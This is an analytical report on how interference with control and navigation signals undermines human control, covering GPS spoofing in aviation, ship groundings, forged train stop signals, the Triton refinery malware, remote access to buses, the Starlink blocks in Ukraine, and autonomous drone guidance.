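Newer figures are hard to reconcile. IATA put GPS losses at 59 per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to the Asia Insurance Post. The 2025 rate is well below the 80 in Faqir's slides, and interference is unlikely to have fallen that much. MiGFlug's *GPS Spoofing Up 193%* (2026), a company blog post that cites IATA's annual safety report, reports that jamming rose 67 per cent and spoofing rose 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025. IATA may have changed which flights or losses it counts, in which case the rates of 59 and 80 are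 not comparable.

CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, wrote in *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (April 2026) that thousands of interference events were happening every day. These events are very unevenly spread. Six governments told ICAO that interference, some of it from Kaliningrad, affected more than 27 per cent of flights in the Baltic region in April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*.

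### How a false position sets off a terrain warning

Airliners carry a system that warns the crew when they are about to hit the ground. The basic version measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter, so GPS spoofing doesn't affect it. The enhanced version looks ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and GPS altitude with a stored map of the terrain. If a false signal puts the altitude at 500 m when the aircraft is cruising at 11,000 m, the software finds hills ahead that are higher than that, and a loud voice tells the pilots to pull up.

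Pilots can stop the flight computer from using GPS, but OPSGROUP explains that the receiver stays on and keeps sending false data to the terrain warning system and other systems, such as the aircraft's clock. Many pilots wrongly believe that this step also turns off the receiver or protects the warning system. Most cockpits have no specific alert for spoofing, so the crew must work out the cause from its effects.

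A satellite navigation receiver can remain faulty for hours after the interference ends. It stores data on each satellite's orbit and replaces that data once it is out of date. Spoofed signals often carry a future date, so the receiver may keep false orbit data long after it should have been replaced. The receiver can seem to have recovered at first because it has good data for the satellites overhead. As those set and others rise, it begins to combine genuine signals with false orbit data, and the position it calculates becomes steadily less accurate.

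OPSGROUP thinks a navigation receiver may have kept restarting with bad data on a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The aircraft encountered spoofing early in the flight, and its recorded track was erratic for the rest of the journey. The jagged jumps fit this explanation better than they fit the smooth drift of motion sensors, but this is an inference from the track.

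Most crews can restore their systems in flight, though OPSGROUP found that a growing number could not do so before landing. Some receivers had to go back to the manufacturer. The terrain warning system is a particular problem because crews often cannot reset it in the air, and false warnings can continue until landing. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes ICAO on aircraft that reach the North Atlantic still affected by earlier spoofing, which adds to the work of pilots and controllers there. One oceanic control centre told OPSGROUP that the share of its traffic with GPS failures rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 3 per cent in June.

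### When crews stop believing the warning

Pilots train to obey a "pull up" warning without stopping to ask why. Warning systems and that reflex have helped make crashes into terrain rare, and OPSGROUP was most concerned that false warnings were weakening the reflex. Crews had begun to doubt warnings and react late. Some crews also said they had missed genuine alerts of other kinds among the many false ones. OPSGROUP calls this "spoofing fatigue", and people who must approve an AI agent's every action can develop something similar.

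The group also surveyed 1,997 people, nearly all of them pilots. About 70 per cent rated their concern about the effect on flight safety as very high or extreme. Of the respondents, 74 per cent had experienced spoofing, and such pilots were probably more likely to answer, so the result can't be taken as the view of pilots in general. The question also measured concern rather than reaction times.

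Aviation safety officials were less worried at the time, telling The Wall Street Journal that spoofing had disrupted some flights but hadn't posed major safety risks. The two views are compatible, since OPSGROUP was mainly worried about possible future accidents. Officials have since moved towards the pilots' position. An ICAO commission expressed "grave concerns" in 2025, according to ICAO's *Updates on GNSS RFI matters and its future management*. In ICAO's August 2026 presentation, the European task force ranks false terrain warnings from stray spoofing as the most severe threat in the cockpit.

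Obeying every warning isn't safe either. A hard pull-up at cruising altitude can stall an aircraft, and some crews reported their speed falling rapidly into the danger range. A sudden climb can also put an aircraft in the path of another. One control centre logged 36 terrain warnings and eight uncoordinated climbs due to spoofing between January and July 2024. A crew that breaks off a landing because of a false warning is likely to get the same warning on the next attempt.

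OPSGROUP therefore advises crews to obey the system's basic warnings immediately, but says they can switch off the look-ahead warnings while cruising if their airline allows it. It suggests tying the reminder to switch them back on to a place on the route instead of a time, because spoofing may have changed the clock.

OPSGROUP also wants airlines to replace the instant response with a short assessment of perhaps five seconds. That is sensible at 11,000 m, where there is no terrain to hit. But an aircraft flying at 150 knots covers nearly 400 m in five seconds, and near a mountain that could be all the distance it has to avoid a crash. The proposal would reduce the danger from false warnings but delay pilots' response to real ones, and OPSGROUP does not estimate how the two effects compare.

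### The New Mexico air ambulance

The crash near Ruidoso in May 2026 involved jamming. The pilots lost GPS, and there is no sign that they received a false position. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), they left Roswell shortly before midnight to collect a patient, after an official notice had warned them that GPS might be unavailable. About eight minutes into the flight, the pilot told the controller that the aircraft had lost GPS and needed a heading.

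Less than a minute later, the controller phoned a supervisor to have the jamming stopped. The supervisor contacted the military about four minutes after that, and the aircraft's broadcasts returned to normal just over six minutes after the controller's call. Meanwhile, the controller was handling three other aircraft that had lost GPS, one of which needed extra help to navigate.

At 00:08 the crew reported they could see Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them for a visual approach. The supervisor told the military it could resume jamming, and at 00:10 the broadcasts became sparse again. The night was moonless, and the Capitan Mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport. The aircraft flew into the mountains at about 00:15, some 70 m below a radio station at the summit, and all four people on board died.

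The medical plane's GPS was jammed, and investigators blame the jamming for its failure, according to *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026). The jamming's role in the crash is only suspected. In August the NTSB said it had not determined the probable cause or any contributing factors (Stars and Stripes, 2026). A US Department of the Interior safety bulletin, *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), says jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation, which is a weaker claim than saying it contributed to the crash.

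Jamming could have mattered if it disabled a map display or look-ahead terrain warnings in the last five minutes, though the NTSB has not said whether the aircraft had either. But the crew had chosen to fly by sight, and a separate tracker on board reported GPS positions throughout the flight, so the jamming did not block every receiver. Investigators have not explained why the aircraft climbed during its last 40 seconds, but the pilots may have seen the mountain or heard a warning.

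### Two ships aground and one near miss

The ferry *Marco Polo* ran aground off southern Sweden on 22 October 2023 with 75 people on board. In its final report, *MARCO POLO* (2025), the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority found that an old GPS receiver had a date fault, which set its calendar back to 2004 at 2 a.m. The Authority found no interference, and a national monitoring network registered no GPS disruption in the area.

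The electronic chart rejected the faulty signal and switched to dead reckoning, using an earlier estimate of the current. Alarms sounded on the bridge for ten minutes as one officer was handing over to another. The departing officer had seen similar faults before and assumed that his colleague knew what to do. The crew acknowledged every alarm but took no further action. After that, only a small label at the side of the chart showed that the position came from dead reckoning.

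The chart showed the ferry drifting two degrees to the right, but it was drifting two or three degrees to the left. At 17 knots, an error of four to five degrees moves a ship between 2 and 3 km sideways every hour. Three hours after the alarms, the ferry passed in fog on the wrong side of an island, while the chart showed it on its planned route.

The ferry hit a shoal at 05:13 and shook for about 20 seconds. The captain came to the bridge and checked the chart, which still showed the ship on course, so the voyage continued. Eleven minutes later the ferry ran hard aground. The chart now placed it in water 30 m deep, and the captain concluded that the engines had failed to drive it. When a rescue coordinator ashore told him that he appeared to be on a shoal, he disagreed, citing the chart. He accepted this only after the coordinator called again, 85 minutes after the second grounding, and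 asked him to check a paper chart.

The coordinator had the ship's correct position because its AIS broadcasts used its other GPS receiver, which was working. The radar picture was also correct, and the depth sounder would have helped, but nobody had switched it on. The investigators blamed inadequate procedures for navigating after the loss of GPS, and named the crew's reliance on a single navigation method as a contributing cause. This crew dismissed real alarms, unlike the pilots in OPSGROUP's survey.

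The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground off Jeddah in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025, and GPS interference is the suspected cause. *Spoofing grounding* (Maritime Risk International, 2025) reports that the ship's AIS positions jumped about and at one point placed it some 80 km inland. The day before the grounding, several ships had reported hours of GPS interference in the Red Sea to a British naval information service. Tracking companies concluded that spoofing had caused the grounding, but *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* (Inside GNSS) notes that the ship's operator had not confirmed this. No investigating authority appears to have published findings.

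Spoofing is therefore only a suspected cause. The AIS data are good evidence that false signals reached the ship, but they don't show what the crew saw or believed. On the *Marco Polo*, the AIS broadcasts were right even though the chart was wrong. The crew of the *MSC Antonia* might have ignored a position in the desert and run aground for some other reason, or a smaller error might have misled them earlier.

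Another ship avoided running aground on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. One of its three GPS units developed a fault, probably in the antenna, and every navigation display showed the wrong position, according to gCaptain. The ship came within 200 m of Bond Reef, which ships normally pass at about 1,500 m. The pilot saw that a navigation light marking the reef was showing red and ordered a turn just as the electronic system raised an alert.

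## Incidents in which the stop or control channel was the weak point

The officers on the *Marco Polo* had full control of their ship but ran it aground because they trusted a wrong position. In other incidents, the controls were the weak point because someone other than the operator could use or disable them.

### Forged stop orders on the railways

Polish trains have an emergency system called radio-stop, which can halt them remotely. If a driver finds a tree across the line, for example, one signal can stop the other trains nearby, even if the driver doesn't know which trains they are.

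On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody sent false radio-stop signals in the Polish province of West Pomerania and delayed more than 20 services, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions over that weekend. False signals stopped another 25 passenger trains by 1 p.m. the following Tuesday (TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*). Police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer.

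The trains received a simple forged stop order and halted, as designed. Radio Poland reported widespread concern that apparently anyone could send one.

The false signals caused less disruption than an ordinary breakdown the year before. In March 2022, a failure of the electronic traffic control systems led to 457 trains being cancelled and 1,328 delayed, according to *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*.

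American freight trains have a similar weakness, though no one is known to have exploited it. A device on the last wagon exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes on command. In July 2025 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that an attacker could send this device false brake commands. The messages include a check for transmission errors but no adequate proof of who sent them. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) lists a sudden stop and brake failure as possible results. Brake failure would be much worse, because the driver could be unable to stop the train.

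The weakness affects every version of the protocol, but an attacker can't exploit it over the internet and would presumably have to be within radio range. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known about the problem for 20 years. The manufacturer Siemens said it planned no software fix because the flaw lies in the shared standard. A manufacturer would struggle to fix it alone, since its devices have to work with everyone else's. The Association of American Railroads is working on new equipment and protocols. In the meantime, CISA recommends firewalls and keeping control systems off the internet, which is sensible general advice but does little for a weakness in a radio link.

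### A blocked shutdown at a refinery

False stops mostly cause delays, but a failure to stop can kill people, so refineries have automatic safety systems that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. In 2017, hackers used malware that researchers call Triton to attack one of these systems at a refinery outside the United States.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the hackers wanted the malware to keep the safety system from working while it appeared to operate normally. This would have combined two kinds of override failure by blocking the automatic stop order and giving staff a false picture of the plant, which would have left them less reason to shut it down by hand.

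The attack failed because the malware caused a fault and the safety system responded by shutting down the refinery twice. Shutting down was a good default for a plant that has a safe state to fall back to. However, the shutdowns do not show that the system would have caught better-written malware, which might have caused no fault.

Who carried out the attack is less certain than what happened. The Department of Justice charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, but an indictment is only an allegation. The indictment also alleges that the group researched similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them. When prosecutors unsealed the charges in March 2022, the FBI warned that the institute was still targeting energy companies.

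### A bus maker with its own access

The Norwegian public transport operator Ruter found a potential override, though nobody had hacked it. In 2025 it put two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL, inside a mountain, where they had no outside connection, and examined what their makers could do to them.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* found that the VDL bus couldn't receive software updates remotely. The Yutong bus could, over a mobile connection that also gave Yutong access to the control system for the battery and power supply. The report concludes that "in theory" Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet.

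Some later accounts put the finding more strongly than Ruter did. Fortune (2025) quoted Ruter's "in theory" but opened by reporting that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", and a commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, says Yutong can disable the buses at will. Ruter reported a capability and did not accuse Yutong of ever having used it. Yutong replied that it "strictly complies" with the laws of the countries where it operates, according to Telegrafi's *'Alarm' in Norway as Chinese-made buses can reportedly be stopped remotely*. That may well be true, but it does not address Yutong's access to the buses, which was the subject of the test.

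Even if Yutong acts well, its remote access might not be safe, because it depends on the security of the systems it runs on. Experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, though the platform's provider has since fixed them.

Ruter could cut the connection fairly easily, because everything critical on the bus communicates through a single point, but it would then lose remote updates, including any security fixes. It is therefore adding a way to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before the bus receives them. Ruter expects later buses to be harder to protect because their systems will be more tightly integrated.

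### How SpaceX cut Russia off

Yutong's power over the buses is theoretical, but SpaceX has used its control of Starlink, its satellite internet service, in the war in Ukraine. Both armies came to depend on the service, although Russia was never supposed to have access.

Russian forces had used smuggled Starlink terminals since 2023. Soldiers streamed drone video to headquarters far behind the front, where commanders watched it and directed individual men by radio or text message. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) suggests one reason Kyiv and SpaceX tolerated this for so long: Ukraine's own troops had many more unverified terminals than the Russians did, and a block could have disconnected those too.

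The balance changed when Russia began putting Starlink terminals on drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), Russian units started in November 2025 with the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, with an average range of 30 km. In mid-January 2026 they added terminals to the BM-35, which could reportedly fly up to 500 km with Starlink. Operators could watch live video and steer the drones into moving vehicles, and Ukrainian jamming had little effect. During January Russia hit traffic on a main supply road and other targets up to 100 km behind the front. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that a drone controlled through Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours on 26 January.

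The next day Russian drones hit a passenger train in Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. The Insider calls the attack the formal pretext for Ukraine's campaign against Russian use of Starlink. But the Ukrainian electronic warfare expert Serhiy Beskrestnov thought the drones had probably been relaying signals to one another, and mentioned Starlink only as a possibility.

The first of the block's two stages was a speed limit. By 31 January, terminals in Ukraine lost their connection if they moved faster than 90 km/h. A Russian blogger put the BM-35's speed at 150 to 200 km/h, so the limit would have disabled it without affecting terminals in hospitals, homes or trenches. But it would miss other Russian reconnaissance drones, which the same blogger said flew at 40 to 60 km/h, and every terminal in a Russian command post. On 1 February SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that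 the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to "have worked", TechSpot reported.

The next day, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced the second stage, in which only terminals on an official whitelist would work in Ukraine. Ukraine compiles the list and SpaceX enforces it on the network. On 5 February, Fedorov said that the first group of listed military terminals was working and that Russian terminals were blocked.

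SpaceX blocked Russian pilots' orders to their drones by closing the command links, which ran through its network. It didn't need to jam anything or send the drones any orders. This gave Ukraine a result that its own jammers had failed to achieve.

### What the block did, and how Russia got around it

Most of the evidence for the effect comes from Ukraine. The strongest claim, from a government communications centre, was that Russian assaults had been suspended (The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*). A General Staff source said only that there were fewer attacks in some areas (bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026)). The second claim is easier to believe, though a quiet fortnight in winter could have other causes.

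Russian complaints are better evidence, because Russia's supporters had little reason to exaggerate Ukraine's success. Russian military bloggers protested loudly about the loss. On 18 February the Russian minister for digital development tried to reassure the troops that Rassvet, a Russian satellite network, was coming.

A Ukrainian deputy battalion commander told Post (2026), in *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*, that Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept. A spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces said that Russia was making fewer strikes with remotely piloted drones in the Zaporizhzhia area but had started dropping more glide bombs. The Institute for the Study of War says that Rubikon, Russia's best-known drone unit, stopped giving detailed locations for its strikes after 4 February. That fits a loss of range, but the unit could have had other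 reasons for withholding the locations.

Russia used several substitutes, including mesh networks, in which each drone relays signals to the next until they reach the operator. A mesh network is harder to jam than a single link because the signal can take another path, but it requires many suitably equipped drones in the air at once. Russia was using these networks before the block. Beskrestnov attributed an attack on a miners' bus to them on 1 February, the day Musk declared success. The attack killed at least 12 people.

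Replacing Starlink itself took longer. In February, a Ukrainian commander estimated that Russia would need about six months to find an alternative. *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that Rassvet was steering Russian drones over the front by October, although analysts described the network as small, slow to launch and partly broken. If that report is correct, the estimate was roughly right, and the block gave Ukraine months of reduced pressure.

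Russia also tried to get its terminals onto the whitelist. In July 2026 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, arrested a man in Dnipro and said he had registered more than 1,000 terminals for Russia. He signed them up at post offices under other people's names, according to 24 Канал's *СБУ разоблачила украинца, активировавшего 1000 терминалов Starlink для оккупантов* (2026). The SBU said two other people in Kyiv had registered 76 with false passports and the unwitting help of a postal worker (InternetUA's *Двоє киян активували для росіян понад 70 терміналів Starlink* (2026)). Ракурс's *Российский агент зарегистрировал для оккупантов 27 «Старлинков»* reports that an agent in the town of Izium registered 27, one of which turned up with Russian troops in occupied territory.

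The SBU says it blocked all the terminals in the Dnipro and Kyiv cases, but this covers only the ones it found, and it has not publicly established how much Russia used them before that. In each of these cases the whitelist worked as designed and approved a listed terminal that was in the wrong hands, which is the same failure as the thief with the pilot's password, on a much larger scale.

The speed limit still gave some protection. Ordinary terminals lose their connection at an average of just over 70 km/h, but the Ukrainian military has special accounts that are exempt from the limit, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). A terminal that an agent had registered as civilian would therefore be of little use on a fast drone, though it could still serve a command post.

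### The same switch, used on Ukraine

The exemption then became a weakness for Ukraine. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) describes how Ukrainian drones had since the spring used SpaceX's network to hit moving targets dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. They connected through Starshield, the military version of the service. On the night of 13 October 2026, the drones began to lose their connections in flight without warning.

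Reports differ on the speed limit. Militarnyi gives a range of 72 to 161 km/h across different units, while Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) describes a limit of 160 km/h that fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and then rose again. Troops had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. The limits also slowed the interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Shaheds.

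Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official replied that "no such request was ever made by the president", but this does not rule out a request from someone else in the White House. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits are up to the military or the president.

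Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity, also suspected political pressure but did not rule out a software fault. He pointed out that limiting Starshield could not directly stop the refinery attacks, because Ukraine can't use Starlink over Russia. The limits could still have been a way to put pressure on Kyiv.

Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that the Starlink speed limits had been lifted (Ravid, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, 2026). A few days later, the Pentagon's inspector general declined a request from senators of both parties to investigate (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Pentagon watchdog refuses bipartisan Senate request to probe Ukraine Starlink outages*, 2026). By 13 November the limits were back, and senators were demanding to know who had ordered them (Bellini, *Starshield speed limits return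 in Ukraine as senators demand to know*, 2026). Their return makes a software fault a less plausible explanation.

Ukraine flies the drones over a link that SpaceX operates and Germany reportedly pays for, under a contract that runs until April 2027. If Musk is right, the US government can restrict the link at any time. SpaceX has the technical means to cut it, but the authority to order this may lie elsewhere. A month after the first limits, even US senators could not establish who had ordered them.

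### The case for a stop signal anyone can send

Making trains check who sent a stop signal could prevent incidents like those in Poland, but every check will sometimes reject a genuine order. For example, a radio may be damaged, a key may have expired, or the person who sees the danger may not be authorized to send the signal.

An example with invented numbers shows why a railway might prefer to leave the signal open. The railway has 20 real emergencies a year, and a strict check would wrongly reject 1 per cent of genuine stop orders, which means one missed stop every five years. An open system would suffer 100 false stops a year, or 500 over the same period. The open system is then the better choice if one missed stop does more harm than 500 false ones, as it easily could if it led to a collision between two passenger trains.

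PKP PLK, which runs Poland's railway network, came closest to publicly defending the open design. Its spokesman said that the false signals had put no passengers in danger. *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reports that the company also said radio-stop was not part of rail traffic control. This defence is reasonable but limited, because if the two systems are separate, someone who abuses the signal can still halt a train but can't use it to send one into the path of another.

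But the argument holds only if false stops stay few enough to tolerate and stopping is safe. Accidental ones happen at a fairly steady rate, but an attacker who finds a signal that works can repeat it and choose the worst moment. Frequent false stops could also make staff slower to believe a real one, as happened to pilots with terrain warnings. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but a drone that stops its motors falls. The American brake link is a poor candidate for openness on either count, since a false command might leave a train without working brakes. The US industry is now looking for a replacement.

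The Starlink whitelist shows that a strict check can block or delay legitimate users. It applied to every terminal in Ukraine, so a Ukrainian unit that had not registered lost its connection just as a Russian one did. Fedorov could not report that the first group of military terminals was working until three days after he announced the list. Ukraine could accept that delay because it was choosing when to impose the check, but a train driver with a few seconds to prevent a collision could not.

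Designers can apply different standards to different orders. A railway could let anyone nearby stop a train but require proof of identity from whoever tells it to move again. A forged stop signal would then cause only a delay, and a failed identity check would leave the train standing. This works only where standing still is safe, and an attacker could still keep the trains from running. The choice is harder for an AI agent because stopping halfway through a task may itself do damage.

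In October the network correctly recognised the Ukrainian military's accounts, which made it possible to slow those accounts in particular. Better cryptography would not have kept Ukraine's drones connected, because stricter checks don't protect against whoever decides which users are genuine. A second network that Ukraine controlled might have kept them connected, but Kuragina explains that replacing Starlink is not easy.

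## How militaries responded, and what that did to human control

An army that can't rely on radio or satellite signals can protect the link to its drones, add more routes for it, or build drones that need no link. Ukraine and Russia have done all three, and each approach leaves the person in charge with a different amount of control.

### Cable and relays

A fibre-optic drone unreels a hair-thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera's picture back as light, so radio jamming has no effect on either signal. Russian units were flying such drones at the front by 2024, and Ukrainian units followed.

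Flying a drone by cable preserves human control better than the other responses. The pilot keeps live video and can turn the drone away until the last moment. An enemy would have to reach the cable to forge an order. False satellite signals don't divert the drone, because the pilot steers by what the camera shows. The pilot can still mistake a decoy for a truck, and the cable offers no protection if the wrong person is at the controls.

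The cable can also snag on a tree or snap, and its spool takes up weight that could have gone to fuel or explosives. Cable-guided drones typically had a range of roughly 10 to 20 km in 2025, whereas Russia's BM-35 could reportedly fly 500 km when its pilots steered it through Starlink. Cable therefore suits the front line, but it can't replace the radio link of a drone sent to attack a distant city.

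For longer distances, both armies have used satellite links, and Russia has also relayed signals through mesh networks of drones. A mesh's extra paths can make delivery more reliable. As a hypothetical example, suppose an order has to make five hops and each hop works 95 per cent of the time. A single chain would deliver the order 77 per cent of the time (0.95 to the fifth power), while two chains that fail independently would deliver it about 95 per cent of the time.

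However, both chains end at the same drone. If jamming around the target blocks half of all orders on the last hop, at most half will arrive, no matter how many relays come before it. Relays mainly help against interference along the way, so they help least over a well-defended target, where a pilot is most likely to want to change course or call off the attack.

Relays also give an enemy more equipment to capture. If a relay drone comes down intact with its cryptographic keys on board, whoever finds it may be able to send orders that pass every check. A sensible design would give each relay only keys that its owner can cancel, but the owner has to know the relay is missing before cancelling them.

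### What autonomous guidance replaces

Drones called "autonomous" differ considerably in what a human still does. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a 2026 study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, describes several abilities that are easy to confuse.

The least controversial response is navigation by camera. The drone works out where it is by comparing the ground below with stored images, so jamming and spoofing of satellite signals don't affect it. A person still chooses the destination. American Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated this way in the 1980s, and Molfar reports that Russia now uses a small computer to do it on two of its newer Geran models and on the cheap Molniya.

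Camera navigation needs good pictures of the route. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reports that Russia is photographing terrain to supply them, and that large-scale use still depends on building up the image database. Snow, smoke or darkness would presumably also make it harder to match the camera's view to the stored pictures.

With automatic lock-on, a pilot picks an object in the camera's view and the drone follows it as it moves, even if the link then fails. The pilot still chooses the target, but once the link is lost, nobody can reverse that choice, even if the pilot notices a child beside the target a second later.

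The largest step is to let software search an area and choose what to hit. Molfar states as fact that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock onto a target and keep homing after losing contact with their operators. Its claims about weapons that find and choose their own targets rely on reports from Ukrainian intelligence, which are weaker evidence.

| Drone | Who picks the target | Can anyone stop it in flight? |
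|---|---|---|
| Flies to coordinates by satellite or camera navigation | A person, before launch | Only if it also has a working link |
| Steered by radio, directly or through relays | A pilot, during the flight | Yes, while the link works |
| Steered by cable | A pilot, during the flight | Yes, until the cable breaks |
| Locks on to a chosen object | A pilot, during the flight | Yes, until the link fails |
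| Searches for targets itself | Software, in an area a person chose | Only if it also has a working link |

The basic Shahed is in the top row. It has no pilot, so nobody could intervene even before its satellite navigation was jammed. If software then picks a new target, people lose a different kind of control, because a person chose the original target.

Military writers often say that a human is "in the loop" if an operator must approve each attack, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself while an operator watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. A weapon with a human on the loop becomes one with the human out of the loop as soon as its link to the operator fails, so an enemy with a jammer can cause that change, whatever the designers intended.

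### Kyiv, 2 December 2026

Russian drones attacked Kyiv throughout the day on 2 December 2026. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that 29 jet-powered drones targeted the city and its suburbs and that nine people were killed. Officials also reported damage to 37 vehicles, four blocks of flats, a place of education, the German embassy and the National Opera House.

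Serhiy Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert who advises Ukraine's president, said the same day that one defensive system over the capital kept Shaheds from reaching targets by GPS and another disrupted those steered by radio. The drones still hitting Kyiv were therefore relying on their own guidance. NV translates him as saying that they were striking essentially "anywhere", while UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* has "at random". "Anywhere" is the weaker claim, since it could mean only that no district was safe.

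He also said that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally looks for a target until its fuel runs out. This is a lost-link procedure, like the power-company drone's instruction to hold its position and fly home, except that the fallback is to attack. If he is right, jamming the link ends human control of the drone but leaves it able to attack.

Beskrestnov said Russia used a different procedure on 2 December, but NV's report leaves the difference unclear, because in both cases the drone finds its own target.

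All this is one official's account. NV and UNITED24 Media were reporting the same social media post, so neither confirms the other. Beskrestnov may well have seen wreckage or radar tracks that support him, but neither outlet cites any. He also has an interest in the explanation, because an attack that jamming can't stop is a good argument for sending Ukraine more missiles. He pointed out that Ukraine makes its own jammers but has to import the missiles that are effective against Shaheds.

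The account is also hard to disprove from the outcome alone, because a miss can be attributed to jamming and a hit to autonomy. Other explanations fit the same damage. A satellite-guided drone that spoofing had pushed off course would also hit something its operators hadn't chosen. Russia might have deliberately targeted the city centre. Some of the damage came from falling debris, which lands wherever defenders stop a drone.

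The German embassy case shows how hard it is to tell these apart. In its digest of the coverage, h.ua reports both that a drone struck the building and that debris fell between the embassy and the opera house. The German ambassador said there was no finding so far that the strike was deliberate, but Berlin summoned the Russian ambassador anyway. If software chose the target, whoever decided to send armed drones to search the middle of a capital may not have decided to hit an embassy.

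Rannou (2026), in *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day*, gives the air force's figure of 77 drones launched overnight, 52 of them jet-powered. This official count doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers the night before the afternoon strike on the centre, and a drone's engine type doesn't show how it finds its target.

The best independent support for Beskrestnov's account comes from an earlier wreck. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition software inside a Russian drone, so Russia had evidently put such software on a weapon by August. But the same software could help a pilot lock on to an object, so finding it does not by itself prove the headline's claim that the drone chose its target, though a log from the flight might.

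Even if Beskrestnov is right about the drones that got through, most Russian drones may still lack this ability. Suppose Russia sends 100 drones, 20 of which can choose targets themselves, and jamming stops 90 per cent of the other 80. Ignoring guns and missiles, which would reduce both groups, 8 of the jammable drones get through, along with all 20 autonomous ones. Autonomous drones would then make up 20 per cent of the attack but 71 per cent of the drones that strike the city. Good jamming makes autonomous guidance look more common than it is and gives Russia a clear reason to install more of it.

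### Does jamming push people out?

Many people conclude from cases like Kyiv that jamming generally drives armies to remove human control. This follows only if jamming cuts links often enough to matter, commanders prefer a weapon that continues without an operator to one that aborts its mission, cable and relays are unsuitable for the job, and the software is good enough for what the commander wants.

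Jamming is one of several reasons a drone may lack a link. Ukraine's jamming units cut links, but so did the Starlink block, in which a company in effect closed an account. The block put much the same pressure on Russia to do without a link. Long distances and hills have a similar effect, so an army would have some interest in autonomous guidance even if nobody jammed anything.

Molfar's history suggests the same. In 2023, a Russian drone maker told the defence ministry about talks on a guidance system for small attack drones, at a time when Russian companies wanted AI to take over part of the pilot's work. Jamming was already common at the front, so it may have been the motive, though the study doesn't show that it was the only one.

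The argument is strongest for moving targets far behind the front. A drone can reach a power station using only coordinates, but a convoy will have moved by the time the drone arrives. Molfar points out that hitting the convoy takes either a pilot, who needs a satellite service or a chain of relays, or software that can find the vehicles itself. Molfar concludes that this is why Russia is deliberately moving towards full autonomy. The alternatives for this mission are poor, since cable is too short and Russia has lost much of its access to Starlink.

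At short range, jamming has not always pushed people out of control, and cable-guided drones are the clearest evidence of this. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both met heavy jamming at the front and responded with drones controlled through kilometres of optical fibre, which gives the pilot a better link than before.

How good the software needs to be depends on which strikes the army will accept as successes. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits the right target 80 per cent of the time, and a drone that chooses its own target does so 30 per cent of the time. The piloted drone is the better weapon as long as its link works on more than 37.5 per cent of flights (30 ÷ 80). If the army is less strict about targets and counts 75 per cent of the autonomous strikes as successes, the link has to work on more than about 94 per cent of flights (75 ÷ 80).

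In that example the jamming is the same in both cases, and only the standard for success has changed. Molfar similarly argues that a 25 per cent error rate wouldn't deter Russia, which can send enough cheap drones to make up for the mistakes. This is a judgement about Russia, not a measured error rate, but it suggests that poor accuracy restrains an army only if the army minds hitting the wrong target. An army that wants to avoid killing civilians has much more reason to keep a pilot, even under the same interference.

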